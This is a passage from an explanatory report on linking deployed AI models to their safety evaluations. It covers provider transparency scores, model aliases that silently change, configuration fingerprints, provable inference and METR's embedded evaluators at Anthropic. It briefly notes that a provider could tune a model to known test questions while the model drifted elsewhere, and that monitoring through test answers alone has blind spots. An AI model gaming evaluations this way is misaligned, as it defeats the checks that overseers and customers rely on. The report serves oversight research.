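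Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, for a maximum of 37 points. Most were yes-or-no questions worth one point, but a few, such as how many days' notice customers get before a model retires, were worth up to three. They set the scoring rules in advance and attached a quotation and a date to every score. Where documents had changed, they used archived copies from up to a year earlier. They also scored seven hosting services, which run models for other companies, on four questions about hosting. Six of them scored three out of four.

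The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The answers to particular questions are more informative than the average, which combines very different things.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that always refer to the same snapshot | 5 |
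| Permits independent benchmarking in its terms | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot that it evaluated for safety | 1 |
| Publishes enough for an outsider to link a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

(A snapshot is one fixed, uniquely identified version of a model.)

The zero doesn't mean that these companies neglect safety testing. OpenAI published a 40-page safety document for GPT-5 with detailed results for models it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. But customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing the link. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions.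 A customer who requests that snapshot must still trust Anthropic that it produced the answer.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so small differences in rank mean little. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing models. The count of zero is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and a single one would have refuted it. They used only public evidence, so a provider with a low score may still have excellent internal records that link every served model to its tests. A low score isn't evidence of misconduct, but it does mean that a customer or regulator without special access has to take the provider's word.

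Six of the nine providers also discourage outside checks through terms that ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to cover it. Cohere scored the highest percentage of the points available to it, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking outright. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith in the public interest.

### Names that stay the same while the model changes

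Providers usually offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot name should always refer to the same model. An alias refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends, so customers get improvements without changing their own software. But a customer who sees the same alias for months may assume the model hasn't changed when it has.

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that, over 19 months, the name referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed the changes in its release notes, so a careful customer could have followed them, but a customer who recorded only the name would have had a log showing the same entry throughout.

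The bank could have this problem even if it recorded its own updates perfectly. Suppose the assistant passes enquiries in Polish to a rented translation model, which the bank requests by an alias. If the supplier replaces that model on 14 October and the new one confuses "interest-only" with "low-interest", Polish-speaking customers may get bad advice for a reason unrelated to version 184. The bank's log would not show the change. Requesting the model by a snapshot name would have prevented this, but the bank would then have had to test and adopt each new version deliberately.

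Even with a snapshot name, outsiders can't be sure how a system behaves, because the same model can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply by default. Hosts may also store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can change its answers. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed this setting for each model.

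### One fingerprint for everything that shapes behaviour

A record has to cover a system's whole configuration to identify it properly. Azarang lists the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions, the document retrieval settings and the runtime settings. A program could put all of these in one file, in a fixed order, and compute a fingerprint of the file. Two systems with the same fingerprint would have the same recorded configuration, even if their owners gave them different names.

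A version number gives no such assurance, because it is a label that a person or program assigns. The software team whose fourteen evidence records lacked an identity also had the wrong release name in a file for twelve releases in a row, though every fingerprint in that file was correct.

In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for delivering ordinary software and 27 for running AI models and agents. None recorded a fingerprint of the full configuration by default, though two of the AI platforms offered a partial one as an option. Sixteen of the 27 AI platforms recorded the configuration by default as a numbered or named version that nobody is supposed to change afterwards. This is useful but leaves gaps. On Vercel, for example, a deployment can't change, but a customer's routing rules can send its requests to a different model without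 creating a new deployment. Eight of the 27 AI platforms recorded by default who had approved a release and when, compared with 13 of the 20 platforms for ordinary software.

Azarang used Claude to grade every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades. On the question about fingerprints, the two passes agreed on all 20 software platforms and 23 of the 27 AI platforms. In all four disagreements the first grade was higher, and the second pass alone also found no platform that met the standard. Two passes by the same family of models may share a blind spot, but anyone can refute a grade by pointing to a page that describes the missing feature. The survey covers what companies document. Because platforms change quickly, Azarang plans to repeat it by February 2027.

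The bank controls most of its configuration, so it could compute the fingerprint itself each night without waiting for its platform. It would still depend on suppliers for anything it rents, and if a supplier reveals only an alias, the bank can't reliably fingerprint that component.

Azarang also checked whether software projects publish the evidence that their own release procedures call for. The sample was 30 public GitHub repositories, 15 of them chosen because they used tools that sign a statement linking a released file to the process that built it. For five of those 15, an outsider could follow the link from beginning to end. Two others published files for which Azarang could find no signed statement. Azarang couldn't grade the remaining eight, in seven cases because the project released only source code on GitHub and put the finished files on other sites, which Azarang didn't examine.

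Five of the seven projects that an outsider could check had done what they promised. The seven source-only projects may have done so too, but someone who starts from the GitHub page can't tell. Azarang classed them as ungradable under a rule added after both rounds of grading, because the original rules counted a missing file as a failure. The change seems right, but it shows how easily an auditor can conclude that evidence doesn't exist when it is only stored somewhere else. The repositories were also ordinary software projects, whose files stay the same after release. A bank with a new version every night would have to publish its evidence just as often, in a place where the auditor would look.

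### Checking from a distance

An outsider who can't see the internal records can still test the live system. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that certain test results should oblige the provider to act. It would have to repeat its safety evaluation if the model's capabilities or refusals changed by more than a set amount, and update its documentation if the model's answers drifted past a threshold. It would also have to disclose changes to components such as a filter or the standing instructions within a fixed time. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They also acknowledge that a provider could tune its model to the known test questions while the model drifted elsewhere, and that rotating the questions or keeping some secret would reduce this problem but not remove it. The bank therefore has a reason to let its validators hold some test questions that it has never seen.

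Nagaraj proves that monitoring a model only through reported data and test answers can't detect arbitrarily small changes, and concludes that validators also need to inspect the model directly occasionally. The proof doesn't establish how large an undetectable change could be, or whether it would matter to a customer.

Cryptography may eventually let a customer check which model produced an answer. Customers of Replicate, one of the hosts that Abraham and Bucknall studied, can already request a version by its fingerprint and request the same one again months later. A fingerprint is much better than an alias, but the customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it claims to run. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that could remove the need for this trust. The provider publicly commits to a particular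 model and can then attach to each response a mathematical proof that this model produced it.

If the bank had such a system, a customer who received bad advice on 15 October could prove that it came from version 184, and the bank would soon notice a server still running version 183. The overhead is a serious obstacle. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times. The bank might therefore produce proofs only for disputed conversations or ones an auditor picked at random. It would also need to make a new commitment every night. Even then, a proof that version 184 gave the advice wouldn't show that anyone tested that version properly, or that the bank's log lists everything that went into it.

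### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can inspect the record directly only if the company lets them in. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, sets out the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

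Such access can reveal differences between what a company says publicly and what it records privately. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Someone with only the public report could not have known that the company's estimate was so close to two. METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

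The main assessment, published the same day, is a less encouraging example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

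METR could at least tell readers that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly where the gaps are, but can't judge whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way. METR's work had begun in August, and for this assessment Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, so the narrow terms announced in October aren't to blame for these gaps. The first assessments under those terms will be a better test of them.

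Redaction isn't always this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also had outside organisations test early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, the tests covered deception and offensive hacking, among other risks. These tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but they don't establish that customers later received the version the testers saw.

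### How much needs to stay secret

Companies have good reasons not to open their records to everyone. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It told METR that it aimed to redact information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If those developers were less careful, publication could make everyone less safe. A log like the bank's also contains customers' conversations, which an auditor may need to read but the public shouldn't.

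Even sharing a company's unpublished records with an evaluator carries some risk, because every organisation with access to them is another place from which someone could steal them. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in its August update. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

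These arguments are strong for training methods but weak for the facts that would link an evaluation to a live model. A company would reveal practically nothing about how it trained a model by publishing the model's fingerprint, or by stating that the model in service on a given date has the same fingerprint as the one in the safety report. Embedded evaluators could compare the fingerprints and publish the result in a sentence without exposing a trade secret. They could confirm in the same way that the number of updates in the company's log matches the number of versions on its servers.

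Neither of METR's November publications did this, since both were about the pace of research and its risks. They give the public no assurance that Anthropic's records include every change to a released model, or that customers receive the model described in the safety report. METR's staff may now be well placed to check both, but evaluators on site haven't necessarily checked everything they could have looked at.

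Critics doubt that such evaluators can act as a real check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR has since published a conclusion awkward for the company. The point about authority still holds, because although Anthropic likens the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, a bank can't remove its examiners. METR is at least part of a forum in Bovens's terms, since it can question Anthropic and pass judgement in public, but any penalty beyond a damaged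 reputation would have to come from someone else.

A self-modifying system would also produce more versions than a small team of evaluators could examine closely. The bank's assistant would go through 77 versions in the eleven weeks that METR spent on its assessment, and a model updated every five hours would go through nearly 370. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Comparing fingerprints is a highly repeatable test. An evaluator could automate it for every version, leaving staff time to read the test questions, talk to the people who approved exceptions, and try out a few versions chosen without warning.
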